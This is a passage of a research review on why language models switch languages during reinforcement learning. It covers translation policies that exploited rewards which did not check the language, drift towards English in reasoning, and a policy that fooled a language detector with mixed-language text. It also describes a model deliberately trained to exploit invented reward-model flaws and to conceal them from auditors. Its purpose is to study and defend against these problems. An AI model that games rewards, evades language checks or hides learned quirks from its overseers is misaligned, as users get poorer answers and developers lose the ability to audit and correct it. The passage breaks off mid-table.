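However, the language that the reward favours can depend on the judge. When Yin used Claude Haiku 4.5 to compare English answers with their Chinese translations, it rated 82.3% of pairs as ties, preferring the Chinese answer in 15.0% and the English one in 2.6%. If a win scored 1 point and a tie half a point, the Chinese answers would average 0.56 and the English ones 0.44. DeepSeek V4 Flash rated 97.5% of pairs as ties, so it would create almost no incentive in either direction.

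Policies also sample switches towards English much more often than switches away from it. *Multilingual Reasoning Gym* (2026) found that when the prompt was in a language other than English, Chinese or Russian, Qwen3 models usually reasoned in English and sometimes gave the final answer in English too. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) found that models reasoned mainly in English for most prompt languages. Reasoning in English doesn't always lead to an English answer, but these findings suggest which switches a policy is likely to try.

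This difference in frequency could outweigh a difference in reward. Suppose a policy answers 3% of Hindi prompts in English and 0.01% of English prompts in Hindi. With 256 answers per step, training on Hindi prompts would produce about eight switches to English per step, and training on English prompts about one switch to Hindi every 39 steps. Even if the reward for switching to Hindi were five times as large, the policy would have far fewer chances to learn from it.

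Mixed-language prompts may be an exception. A user who writes in both Hindi and English might accept an answer in either language, so the policy could sample both often and lose little quality by using only one. Even a modest reward offset could then determine which language the policy learned to use.

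## Has training exploited rewards that do not check the language?

Yes, this has happened at least in machine translation. In two studies, a policy that usually translated into the requested language stopped doing so in most of its answers because the reward didn't check the language. One policy's non-Chinese output rose from 15% to 69%, and the other's wrong-language output rose from 8% to 92%. Adding a language check to the reward almost eliminated the problem in both studies.

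The evidence outside translation is weaker. One multilingual assistant drifted towards English during training, but the cause is uncertain. A non-exhaustive search of papers from June 2025 onwards found no training run in which a policy switched to a low-resource language to get inflated scores from a general reward model.

### A readability reward that favoured the wrong language

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) trained open models with about 3 billion parameters to translate English into accurate, readable Japanese or Chinese. The reward was the sum of a BLEURT score for accuracy and a readability score. The readability score came from jReadability for Japanese and from TRank, which covers many languages, for Chinese.

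Meta's Llama 3.2 learned to raise its jReadability score by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually stopped writing Japanese at all. In one example, the reward favoured its untranslated English answer, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy, a total of 1.56. A Japanese translation of the same text scored 0.40 and 0.69, a total of 1.09.

The same thing happened when Llama translated into Chinese. The table shows the share of its output that was not Chinese, and how often GPT-4o mini preferred its translations to those of the original model. The "penalty" columns show the results when the researchers gave any non-Chinese output a very bad readability score. Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

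| Training method | Non-Chinese, no penalty | Preferred, no penalty | Non-Chinese, penalty | Preferred, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 14.7% | 50% | 14.7% | 50% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| Dr. GRPO | 70.7% | 28.3% | 1.2% | 69.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% | 0.6% | 74.0% |

The non-Chinese rates are approximate. Ichihara and colleagues calculated each rate as 1 − (outputs detected as Chinese / 851), where 851 is the number of reference translations that their language detector recognized as Chinese. The same detector decided when to apply the penalty, so low rates under the penalty could partly reflect output that merely satisfied the detector. GPT-4o mini's preferences are a more independent check, and they also improved greatly with the penalty.

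This is good evidence of reward hacking. Under GRPO without the penalty, the readability score improved, but BLEURT fell from 0.69 to 0.62 and GPT-4o mini preferred the original model's translations. Changing only the reward prevented the language switch, so ordinary drift during training can't explain it.

### How reward normalization helped

GRPO adds the rewards together before it calculates each answer's advantage, so a reward whose scores vary more has more influence. If two rewards are uncorrelated and have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the correlation between the first reward and the advantage is

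σ₁ / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 for the first reward and 0.98 for the second. Training then mostly follows the second reward, even if the developer considers both equally important.

MO-GRPO instead standardizes each reward separately within the group and adds the results:

advantage = (accuracy − group mean) / group standard deviation + (readability − group mean) / group standard deviation

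Both rewards then have a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage if they are uncorrelated.

For example, suppose three Chinese translations each score 0.7 for accuracy and 2.4 for readability, and an English answer scores 0.5 and 3.0. The totals are 3.1 for each Chinese translation and 3.5 for the English answer. GRPO gives the English answer an advantage of 1.73, the highest possible in a group of four. MO-GRPO gives it −1.73 for accuracy and +1.73 for readability, which add up to an advantage of zero.

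The Dr. GRPO results suggest that dividing by the standard deviation didn't cause the problem, since the policy switched languages just as often without that step. In the Japanese task, the researchers avoided reward hacking by fixing the scale of each reward before training, which again suggests that the imbalance between the two rewards was the cause.

Normalization doesn't check the language, so it would not help if both rewards favoured the wrong language. It also gives every reward equal influence, which Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge could be a problem when one reward matters more than another, such as safety more than style. The language penalty was more effective than normalization at keeping the output in Chinese, and with the penalty, ordinary GRPO did almost as well as MO-GRPO.

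### Translation scores that ignored the target language

In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found an even larger switch. They wanted to improve translation into low-resource languages. Few human translations exist for these languages, so the team used MetricX, a model that can score a translation without a human reference. Its scores run from −25 (worst) to 0 (best).

MetricX gave high scores to some translations with obvious errors. When the task was to translate an English sentence into Chinese, a Korean translation scored −2.36 and an English paraphrase scored −3.08. MetricX gave a perfect score to an exact copy of the source sentence.

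Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, an open model that translates between 101 languages, and tested it on 1,414 language directions. The table shows the results with different rewards. The last column, spBLEU, measures overlap with a human translation and was not part of any reward.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.7% | 83 | 17.3 |
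| MetricX alone | 92.4% | 40 | 2.4 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 13.0 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.4% | 65 | 19.5 |

The original model answered in the wrong language often enough for training to reinforce the error. With eight answers per prompt and a switch rate of 7.7%, about 47% of groups would contain at least one answer in the wrong language if the errors were independent. The researchers also chose language directions that the model translated poorly, so answers in the right language may often have been easy to outscore.

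The 92.4% figure doesn't show which languages the policy moved to, and some of the wrong-language output may have been copies of the source text, which MetricX scored highly. The figure therefore isn't evidence that low scores in one language pushed the policy towards another that was scored more leniently.

The language check gave a reward of −25 to any translation in the wrong language. This almost eliminated the switch, but the policy could still exploit another flaw in the reward. Its translations remained too long (the human references averaged 62 tokens), and their spBLEU was lower than before training.

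To fix the length problem, Liu and colleagues added a word-alignment score, which rewards translations whose words correspond to words in the source. If the source has m words, the translation has n words and k pairs match, the score is

F1 = 2k / (m + n)

For example, a ten-word translation scores 0.9 if nine of its words match a ten-word source. Adding ten unnecessary words lowers the score to 0.6. The full reward, called WALAR, adds 20 times this score to the MetricX score, so the unnecessary words would lower the reward by 6 points.

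Scoring by word alignment can create a new incentive to mix languages, because words copied from the source match themselves. The researchers therefore used a second detector to find and remove code-switched passages before calculating the score. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) found that policies can also learn to fool language detectors.

Human evaluation suggests the improvement was real. Annotators compared translations from the original model and the WALAR-trained model, shown in random order. They preferred the trained model's translation in 51% of English-to-Kannada comparisons and rated 39% as ties. For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, the figures were 42% and 34%.

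A similar failure occurred in *Translation with Thought* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026). When the reward measured only similarity of meaning, the policy learned to write vague paraphrases or copy words from the source, and overlap with human translations fell. Adding that overlap to the reward solved the problem.

### Ordinary language confusion

Both translation models sometimes used the wrong language before reinforcement learning began. Such language confusion is an error, unlike ordinary code-switching.

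*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* introduced the Language Confusion Benchmark, which covers 15 languages. In 2,600 prompts, the user writes in a language and expects an answer in it. In another 4,500, an English prompt asks for an answer in a different language. The benchmark uses two main measures:

- The line-level pass rate is the share of answers in which every line is in the right language.
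- The word-level pass rate is the share of the remaining answers that contain no stray foreign words.

If the two rates are L and W, the combined score is 2LW / (L + W), which prevents a high word-level rate from hiding a severe problem. For example, if a model answers only one of 100 Arabic prompts in Arabic, and that answer has no stray words, L is 1% and W is 100%, but the combined score is about 2%.

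The table shows line-level pass rates for three models from 2024.

| Model | Answer in the prompt's language | English prompt asking for another language |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0% | 81.4% |
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 92.4% |

Llama 3 passed the test on every English prompt but failed it on every Korean one. Its successor passed on all the Korean prompts, so the problem can change greatly between versions of a model. *TLPO* (Choo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) still found language confusion in small open models, including Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B.

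In the benchmark study, language confusion was more common in base models and in models whose instruction training was mainly in English. Sampling with more randomness made it worse, and including a few examples in the prompt reduced it.

An increase in language switching during reinforcement learning doesn't prove reward hacking, because training can change a model's behaviour even when the reward carries no useful information. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) therefore includes a control run with random rewards. The translation studies used a different control, training the same starting model with and without a language check.

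Trying to correct language confusion can also cause new problems. When Choo and colleagues tried GRPO with a reward of +1 for answers without confusion and −1 for the rest, the answers became steadily shorter, possibly because a shorter answer has fewer places to make a mistake.

### An assistant that drifted towards English

Raj and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence from tasks other than translation. They used GRPO to train a model on mathematics, multiple-choice questions, workplace tools and structured output such as JSON. None of the rewards checked the language of the answer.

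The model's score on the mathematics benchmark MATH rose by 36 points, but the model became worse at finding answers in passages written in Indian languages. On XQuAD, which tests this skill, its F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) fell from 36.51 to 17.19 in Indian languages and rose from 67.15 to 78.86 in English.

The share of English answers to the Indian-language questions rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. One table in the paper lists 80% of this model's answers in Indian scripts, which would contradict that figure, but according to its caption, the researchers did not measure this for the model. An English answer shares few words with a correct answer in Hindi, so much of the 19-point fall could come from using the wrong language. The model may still have found the right information in many of the passages.

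To see whether the reward favoured English, Raj and colleagues looked at 1,148 groups in which the model had answered the same prompt in both Latin and Indian scripts. For each group, they calculated

average reward for Latin-script answers − average reward for Indian-script answers

The average difference was 0.168, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.149 to 0.187. It varied greatly by task:

| Task | Extra reward for Latin script |
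|---|---|
| Structured output | 0.259 |
| Workplace tools | 0.248 |
| Multiple choice | 0.103 |
| Mathematics | 0.001 |

This pattern makes sense because a model can complete many structured-output and workplace tasks with English field names and commands. But Raj and colleagues warn that the difference is only an association. Answers to the same prompt can differ in correctness, length and formatting as well as language. If the model was better at producing valid JSON in English, its English answers would receive higher rewards even with an unbiased reward.

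The difference also depends on which answers are counted. The main estimate excludes very short answers, whose language is hard to identify. Including them reduces the average difference to 0.066 and reverses it in mathematics, where Indian-script answers then score 0.082 higher. A second training run gave a difference of 0.115, but its records were also incomplete. Scoring exact translations of the same answers would be a better test, but the researchers have not done this.

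In new samples from the model, the share of groups containing both scripts fell from 1.7% at step 20 to 0.9% at step 30 and zero at step 40. By then, any bonus for one script would have cancelled out.

A general preference for English can't explain all the results, because the model improved at several other tasks in Indian languages. Its score for translating into those languages, for example, rose from 14.6 to 36.3. Raj and colleagues hypothesize that training improved performance on Indian-language tasks that resembled the training tasks but reduced it on others.

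They also trained a second model from the same starting point, adding Indian-language instructions and a bonus for using the requested script. Its F1 score on the Indian-language questions was 50.4, compared with 17.2 for the first model. However, the second run also changed the number of answers per prompt and other settings, so the bonus may not have caused the improvement.

The improvement didn't last when the researchers trained the second model further with an AI judge as the reward. After 20 steps, its F1 score had fallen to 19.3, or 17.7 in a version that also rewarded the right script, even though the judge could read the whole answer, including its language. The judge may have scored fuller explanations higher than short quotations, but the researchers did not test this.

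### When a policy learned to answer English in Indian scripts

An earlier version of the second run used only Indian-language prompts and rewarded Indian-language answers. The resulting policy also answered English prompts in Indian scripts.

This is the closest documented case to a policy moving into lower-resource languages, but inflated quality scores did not cause it. The reward was designed to favour Indian scripts and no training prompt called for English, so always using an Indian script would have earned the same reward as following the language of the prompt. The policy learned to always use an Indian script.

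To discourage this, Raj and colleagues made 9.9% of the training prompts English in the final version. The case suggests that developers improving a model in one group of languages should keep testing it in others, including English.

### A model trained to exploit invented flaws

In 2025, Marks and colleagues built a model to exploit flaws in reward models. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that they trained the model to believe 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, then trained it to hide this. Most of the invented flaws concerned content or style, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate.

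At least two of the claims depended on language. One was that reward models give higher scores to Spanish answers containing a colour word, and another was that they penalize English loanwords in Hindi answers. The model could exploit both claimed preferences while answering in the language of the prompt, so neither gave it a reason to change language.

The experiment tested auditors, people who try to discover what a model has learned. Four teams investigated the model, and not all succeeded. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later released a version for other researchers to study (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

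Kocher and colleagues tested an auditing method on that version. They ran ordinary text through the model before and after its extra training and recorded which words the training had made more likely. These words, which included "Hindi" and "chocolate", related to at least a third of the 52 flaws. Colour words appeared when they used Spanish or multilingual text, so an audit using only English text could miss a flaw that affects another language.

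An experiment like this can show that a model is able to learn language-specific flaws and that an auditing method can find them. The auditors can check their conclusions because the researchers know exactly which flaws they taught. But it can't show that real reward models have the same flaws, or that a model would discover them during reinforcement learning without first being given descriptions of them.

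Real reward models have equally arbitrary flaws. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) found that Skywork-V2-8B often favoured answers with redundant spacing or invented facts.

### Reward hacking with general evaluators

The nearest example of reward hacking with a general evaluator in multilingual training comes from Zhang and colleagues. They trained a policy for 250 steps on questions about different cultures, using the general language model Qwen2.5 7B as the judge. The reward peaked around step 100 and then fell, while the policy's answers became more random.

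Zhang and colleagues call this reward hacking, but the evidence is weak. The training and validation rewards both fell, which could mean that training had become unstable. They also don't report that the policy changed language.

Some developers have added language checks before seeing a problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) used a multilingual model to reward answers that were similar in meaning to a reference answer. Because such a model can match meanings across languages, the researchers expected it to reward mixed-language answers too. They therefore combined it with a script check:

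reward = 1.5 × similarity + 1.0 × language consistency

The language consistency score is 1 for an answer in the right script and 0 for a mixed one. A mixed answer would need a similarity score 0.67 higher to earn the same reward, so mixing would rarely increase the reward. A large enough gain in similarity could still outweigh the check, although the paper describes it as a hard constraint.

Even with an effective language check, a reward can be exploited in other ways. *Source-Grounded Semantic Reinforcement Learning for Low-Resource Target-Language Generation* (2026) trained a policy with a reward based on relevance to the source text, along with safeguards for language, length and repetition. The researchers still had to deal with reward hacking in the form of unnecessarily wordy answers.

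## Why do reasoning models switch language during reinforcement learning?

Reasoning models switch language mainly because the reward depends only on their final answers, and they often solve more problems when they reason in a language that dominated their training, usually English. In one experiment, reinforcement learning on Ukrainian arithmetic problems cut the Ukrainian share of a small Llama model's words from 83% to 0.3%, while its accuracy rose from 54% to 71%.

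Keeping a model to the user's language usually reduces accuracy less than this example suggests. In the largest comparison, the average drop was 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the model. Most of this switching isn't reward hacking, because the models actually solved more problems. A developer who wants readable reasoning may still need to prevent it.

### DeepSeek-R1's mixed reasoning

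*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known case of this language switching, in a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained it from a base model with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO, without first fine-tuning it on example answers. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and the output followed a set format. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But its chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, the two main languages of the base model's training text.

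For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point before the language-consistency reward is added. A correct answer with half its reasoning in the wrong language then earns 1.5 points in total, and a wrong answer with perfectly consistent reasoning earns 1, so correctness still matters more. But if every answer in a group is correct, the rewards differ only because of language. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of those rewards, so even a few stray words can produce a large negative advantage.

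DeepSeek tested this reward on a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen. Without the reward, the model's language became steadily less consistent during reinforcement learning. With it, consistency stayed stable, mathematics scores were about the same and coding scores fell slightly.

DeepSeek ran this experiment on a much smaller model than R1, and only the coding scores fell, so it is weaker evidence that the language reward made R1 less accurate than later papers often suggest. It is better evidence that reinforcement learning increases mixing and that a simple reward can stop it. Mixing probably didn't help much with mathematics, since stopping it didn't lower those scores.

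### Drift towards English

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) studied a more extreme change, in which the model's reasoning reverts to the language that dominated its pretraining. The paper calls this "cross-lingual collapse." The researchers translated GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, into five languages, then used GRPO to train three small models on each language separately, rewarding only correct answers.

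The table shows three of the five languages. The word shares are approximate and can add up to slightly more than 100%.

| Model | Prompt language | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | Words in prompt language, before | Words in prompt language, after | English words, before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | Chinese | 62.0% | 69.4% | 95.5% | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | Thai | 58.3% | 74.6% | 94.2% | 84.1% | 6.1% |
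| Llama 3.2 (3B) | Ukrainian | 53.8% | 70.9% | 82.9% | 0.3% | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | Chinese | 62.1% | 63.4% | 92.3% | 92.9% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | Thai | 36.6% | 68.3% | 87.2% | 8.3% | 9.4% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | Ukrainian | 34.8% | 39.7% | 98.8% | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| OLMo 2 (1B) | Chinese | 25.5% | 59.8% | 75.8% | 0.3% | 7.1% |
| OLMo 2 (1B) | Thai | 2.5% | 29.7% | 81.7% | 1.4% | 9.5% |
| OLMo 2 (1B) | Ukrainian | 7.4% | 45.2% | 75.8% | 0.3% | 6.0% |

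OLMo 2, trained mainly on English, switched to English in all five languages. The researchers conclude that drift in the other two models is worst in lower-resource languages, but the pattern is uneven. Llama stopped using Ukrainian and kept using Thai, while Qwen did the opposite.

The results fit better with how much English each model used beforehand. Of the five languages, Llama used the most English in Ukrainian and Qwen used the most in Thai, and each model abandoned that language. We would expect this if training can reinforce only what a model already samples. However, the pattern is based on just ten cases, and OLMo 2 abandoned some languages in which it had started with less English.

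A reward can cause this drift without a language offset. Suppose a policy reasons in English on 10% of Ukrainian problems and solves 75% of them, compared with 50% when it reasons in Ukrainian. Out of 1,000 attempts, it would reach 75 correct answers by reasoning in English and 450 by reasoning in Ukrainian, so English would account for 14% of the correct answers. In a simplified form of training where the policy only imitates its correct attempts, the odds of reasoning in English would rise by a factor of 75/50, or 1.5, each round. The policy would reason in English on more than half the problems after six rounds and on more than 90% after eleven.

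The shift to English can be faster on harder problems. If the policy solved 30% of problems in English and 10% in Ukrainian, the odds of an English answer would triple each round, and half of all answers would be in English after two rounds.

The study found a similar effect of difficulty. After 2,000 training steps on Korean GSM8K problems, 94% of Qwen's words on the GSM8K test were still Korean. When the researchers added harder problems to the training data, the Korean share fell to 14.5%. Accuracy on MATH500, a harder test, was 46.7% with the added problems and 27.1% without them. Some of that gain probably came from practising harder mathematics rather than from switching to English.

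The researchers also made Llama's sampling slightly less random while it trained on Ukrainian problems, which made rare switches to English less likely. The final model wrote 81% of its words in Ukrainian, compared with 0.3% without this change, even though the reward still did not depend on language. This supports the idea that drift starts with chance switches that training then reinforces.

Making sampling less random lowered the model's accuracy on Ukrainian GSM8K problems from 70.9% to 65.6%. A language-consistency reward also kept the model in Ukrainian but reduced its accuracy gain. Training on Ukrainian, Korean, Chinese and English together restored most of the model's use of Ukrainian, but accuracy fell to 63.5%. Giving up English may not explain all of these losses. Less random sampling, for example, also makes it harder for the model to discover better solutions in Ukrainian.

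A model can become much more accurate without switching language. Llama's accuracy in Thai rose by 16 points while it continued to write mostly in Thai. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports that a model already fine-tuned to reason in Greek still did so 98.2% of the time after training with a reward for accuracy alone.

### Mixing Chinese and English

Models that work in both Chinese and English tend to mix the two rather than switch fully to one. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) used a Chinese version of MATH500 to compare models from different stages of training. The last column shows the share of tokens that were not in Chinese, excluding mathematical notation.

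| Model | Latest type of training | Answers with a switch | Tokens not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8% | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning and RLHF | 8.8% | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR | 77.4% | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | RLVR | 29.2% | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Fine-tuning and RLHF | 8.4% | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR | 10.9% | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RLVR with a language reward | 27.1% | 0.38% |

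Li and colleagues identify RLVR as the stage that triggers mixing, but call this conclusion preliminary because the models also differ in other parts of their training. They also found that R1-Zero switched languages in fewer answers than R1, which conflicts with DeepSeek's account because R1 was trained with the language reward. They suggest that always choosing the most likely next token in their test may have hidden occasional switches.

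More direct evidence comes from following a small model through reinforcement learning. Language mixing increased during training, and mixed answers earned higher rewards than single-language answers to the same problem. That would lead GRPO to reinforce mixing, although the mixed answers may have been better for reasons other than the mixing.

A model can also learn to mix languages by imitation. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange et al., 2025) compared Qwen and Llama models with versions that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on data produced with R1. The fine-tuned versions mixed languages more, even though DeepSeek had not used reinforcement learning on them. For Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuning raised the average mixing score from 0.07 to 0.23, where 0 means a single language. Mixed-language reasoning in a finished model is therefore not proof that the model's own reinforcement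 learning caused it.

Most switches in QwQ-32B-Preview were short. While reasoning in Chinese, the model might use the English word "undefined", which takes one token instead of two and is less ambiguous than the Chinese alternatives. It also used English for technical terms and set phrases such as "Final Answer". Sometimes it changed language entirely when it got stuck, but it often still failed to solve the problem.

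To test whether mixing languages helped, Li and colleagues blocked the model from producing English words when it answered Chinese prompts. Its accuracy on MATH500 fell by 5.6 percentage points, or 28 of the 500 problems. This is causal evidence that the ban hurt accuracy, but they acknowledge that such a strict ban may itself reduce performance. The model had learned to reason with English terms available and had no chance to adapt.

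On problems from the Gaokao, China's college entrance exam, the same ban improved accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that the model had seen more such problems in Chinese but still switched to English out of habit. They then trained a small classifier to predict from the model's activations when a switch would help, and used it to block or force switches. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 on the Gaokao problems. Better-timed switches can help, but the gains were small and varied considerably between test sets.

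For some languages, the reasoning language matters much more. Wang, Lange and colleagues gave three R1-based models logic puzzles in six languages and restricted which script they could reason in. With Hindi prompts, accuracy was 44% to 115% higher in relative terms when the models had to use Latin letters than when they could reason freely. Accuracy on Arabic and Japanese prompts also improved when the models reasoned in Latin or Chinese characters. With English, French and Chinese prompts, the models did best in the prompt's own script, and forcing them to use the other script lowered accuracy.

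These models tended to mix languages more on harder puzzles, but usually gave their final answers in the language of the prompt. Wang, Lange and colleagues also examined the most likely next token at each layer. With Hindi prompts, these tokens were mostly in Latin script until the last few layers. A written switch to English may therefore reflect how the model was already processing the problem, though this evidence is correlational.

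Using several languages during training can improve performance on English questions. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) changed GRPO in *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* so that each group contained one answer in any language the model chose and four in randomly selected languages. Across four English benchmarks, Qwen2.5 7B averaged 70.6% after this training and 66.8% after ordinary GRPO with only English answers. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 48.6% and 46.9%. Other languages may have led the models to solutions they would not have tried in English, but more varied prompts could have helped for reasons unrelated to language.

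### What does it cost to reason in the user's language?

Banning English in a finished model may exaggerate how much the ban hurts performance, because the model wasn't trained to reason without English. *GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, instead compared models trained to reason in different languages. The researchers trained nine models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters on reasoning puzzles in 11 languages. Some runs gave a bonus for reasoning in English and others for reasoning in the prompt's language. The bonus was worth half as much as a correct answer, and only correct answers could earn it.

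Rewarding English reasoning gave an average advantage of 1.3 to 4.1 points, depending on the model, in the languages each model had trained on. The advantage was much larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French, German, Chinese and Japanese. On easier mathematics problems, it was at least 10 points in some languages for the smallest Gemma model.

In a few runs, models kept reasoning in the prompt's language despite the bonus for English. Their accuracy was close to that of models rewarded for using the prompt's language. This suggests that the advantage came from reasoning in English rather than from some other effect of the bonus.

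The averages probably understate the downside for languages a model handles poorly, because Dobler and colleagues rewarded reasoning in the prompt's language only if the model already used that language in at least 2.5% of its reasoning. For most of the Qwen3 models that had already been through further training, Chinese was the only non-English language to qualify. The researchers ran each experiment only once.

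If the reward ignored language, even a small advantage in accuracy could gradually shift a model toward one language. In the simplified model of training above, a policy that solved 70% of problems in English and 67% in another language would go from using English 10% of the time to 50% in about 50 rounds. The Apple study doesn't test this, because every run rewarded a particular language.

The averages also hide some large losses. When Gemma 3 4B trained on Bengali prompts with a bonus for Bengali reasoning, it ended up worse at easier mathematics than before training. With a bonus for English reasoning, it improved. But three Qwen3 models lost 12 to 16 points on harder mathematics in their training languages even with the English bonus. Training on English prompts largely prevented these losses, so the prompts may have contributed more to them than the language of reasoning did.

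A language reward can fail if the policy almost never uses the desired language. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on some Japanese examples, then trained it with a reward for reasoning in Japanese. After 15,000 GRPO steps, only 6 of 192 reasoning samples contained any Japanese, and only when the prompt had explicitly asked for it. A version with extra Japanese pretraining reached 100% within a few hundred steps.

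That version was competitive with English-reasoning models on most English benchmarks but did worse on Japanese science and mathematics questions. Jinnai suspects this was because most training problems were in English, even though the reasoning was in Japanese. If so, better training data could narrow the gap.

*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes another success with fairly little loss in benchmark performance. Its developers multiplied the reward by a term for the language and script of the reasoning. Their larger model learned to reason in Cantonese, and its benchmark average ended within 1.20 points of an earlier version that lacked this ability.

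### Does limiting drift have to limit reward?

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove three theorems that seem to make a loss of accuracy unavoidable. They define a model's language drift as its KL divergence from human writing. For a given prompt, this is

drift = average of ln(human probability / model probability)

where the average is over the reasoning and answers that people would write. Drift is zero when the two distributions match, and becomes large when the model is very unlikely to write something that people often write.

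In plain words, the theorems are:

1. RLVR sets no upper limit on drift. The reward depends only on the answer, so the reasoning can change in any way that leaves the answer correct.
2. Supervised fine-tuning does set a limit, because it trains the model to match a fixed collection of example texts.
3. For any limit on drift, a looser limit would allow a higher maximum reward.

The proof of the third theorem, which seems to rule out readable reasoning without a loss of reward, depends on how certain the model is of the answer rather than on the language of its reasoning. To earn the maximum reward, a model must always give the most likely correct answer. People sometimes give other answers, so a model that never does has infinite drift by this definition.

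For example, suppose people answer a question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are equally likely whatever reasoning they write. A model writes exactly the same reasoning as people do, but answers correctly with probability p. Its drift is

0.8 ln(0.8 / p) + 0.2 ln(0.2 / (1 − p))

This is 0 when p is 0.8, 0.43 when p is 0.99 and 0.88 when p is 0.999. The drift grows without limit as the model becomes more reliable, even though its reasoning hasn't changed.

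Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that drift can come entirely from the answers, but argue that this still counts as a change in language. In their view, if people's reasoning on a very hard problem leads to the wrong answer, a model that writes the same reasoning and then answers correctly must be using the words differently. This argument may apply to some problems that people can't solve, but not to a model that writes ordinary, correct solutions more reliably than people do.

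The theorem also doesn't show that a rule about language must lower the reward. A policy that always reasons in Korean and always answers correctly would earn the maximum reward. If a real model loses accuracy when it has to use Korean, that is because it reasons less well in Korean, which more training might fix.

Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't show how much reward a model would lose if its drift were limited. Sullivan and Koller note that a model may need very little drift to perform well enough on some tasks. They did not test the third theorem experimentally. They also doubt that language mixing should count as drift, because bilingual people do it too.

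Sullivan and Koller compared how readable reasoning was after RLVR and after supervised fine-tuning. They trained three small models on GSM8K and had other models guess each final answer from part of the reasoning. Llama's and Gemma's reasoning was harder to follow after RLVR, but there was almost no difference for Qwen. Qwen could already solve many of the problems before training, so they suggest that drift occurs when a model has to learn new ways of solving problems. Three small models and one dataset are limited evidence for this, and the experiment did not test switching between languages.

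### When is switching reward hacking?

One way to classify a switch is to prevent it and see how the quality of the answers changes. If quality falls, the switch was probably helping the model reason. If quality stays the same, the reward neither encouraged nor discouraged the switch. If quality improves and the reward had favoured the switch, it was reward hacking.

| Case | Result of preventing the switch | Best description |
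|---|---|---|
| Llama, Ukrainian arithmetic | Smaller accuracy gain | Useful computation |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, MATH500 | Accuracy fell by 5.6 points | Useful computation, though the ban may exaggerate it |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, Gaokao problems | Accuracy rose | Unhelpful habit |
| DeepSeek's 7B model, mathematics | Scores stayed about level | Unrewarded freedom |
| Translation policies | Translations improved | Reward hacking |

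The Gaokao case isn't reward hacking, because a reward for correct answers would have favoured staying in Chinese. R1-Zero is harder to classify, since DeepSeek did not train a version of it where adding the language reward was the only change. The most cautious description is that R1-Zero was free to mix languages because its reward ignored language. There is no direct evidence that mixing increased its reward.

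Whether the Ukrainian case counts as reward hacking depends on what the developer wanted. If the reasoning was only a hidden scratchpad for finding the right number, switching to English helped the model do the task. But the researchers measured the language of the model's whole output, so a Ukrainian pupil using it as a tutor would have received the explanation in English. If the task included explaining the answer in Ukrainian, the reward left out a requirement and the policy learned to ignore it. That would be reward hacking, even though more final answers were correct.

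A developer may want to prevent even useful switching, because people can't check a model's reasoning for mistakes or signs of misbehaviour if they can't read it. Keeping the reasoning in one language helps but doesn't make all of it meaningful. Jinnai's model reasoned entirely in Japanese, yet 85% of its reasoning traces began with a question about whether it was allowed to solve the problem. This pattern seems to have emerged during reinforcement learning.

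## Can a rule about language in the reward be gamed?

A model can satisfy a language rule without reasoning in the required language, and at least one seems to have learned to do so in training. It answered a Thai mathematics question in a jumble of Thai, English and Chinese, and a language detector classified the whole response as Thai with more than 99.999% confidence.

Checking each reasoning step separately makes the rule harder to game. But stricter rules can penalize legitimate mixing, and some give a correct answer that mixes languages a lower reward than a wrong answer in one language.

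### Three ways to check the language

| Check | Passes when | How a policy could pass without really reasoning in the language |
|---|---|---|
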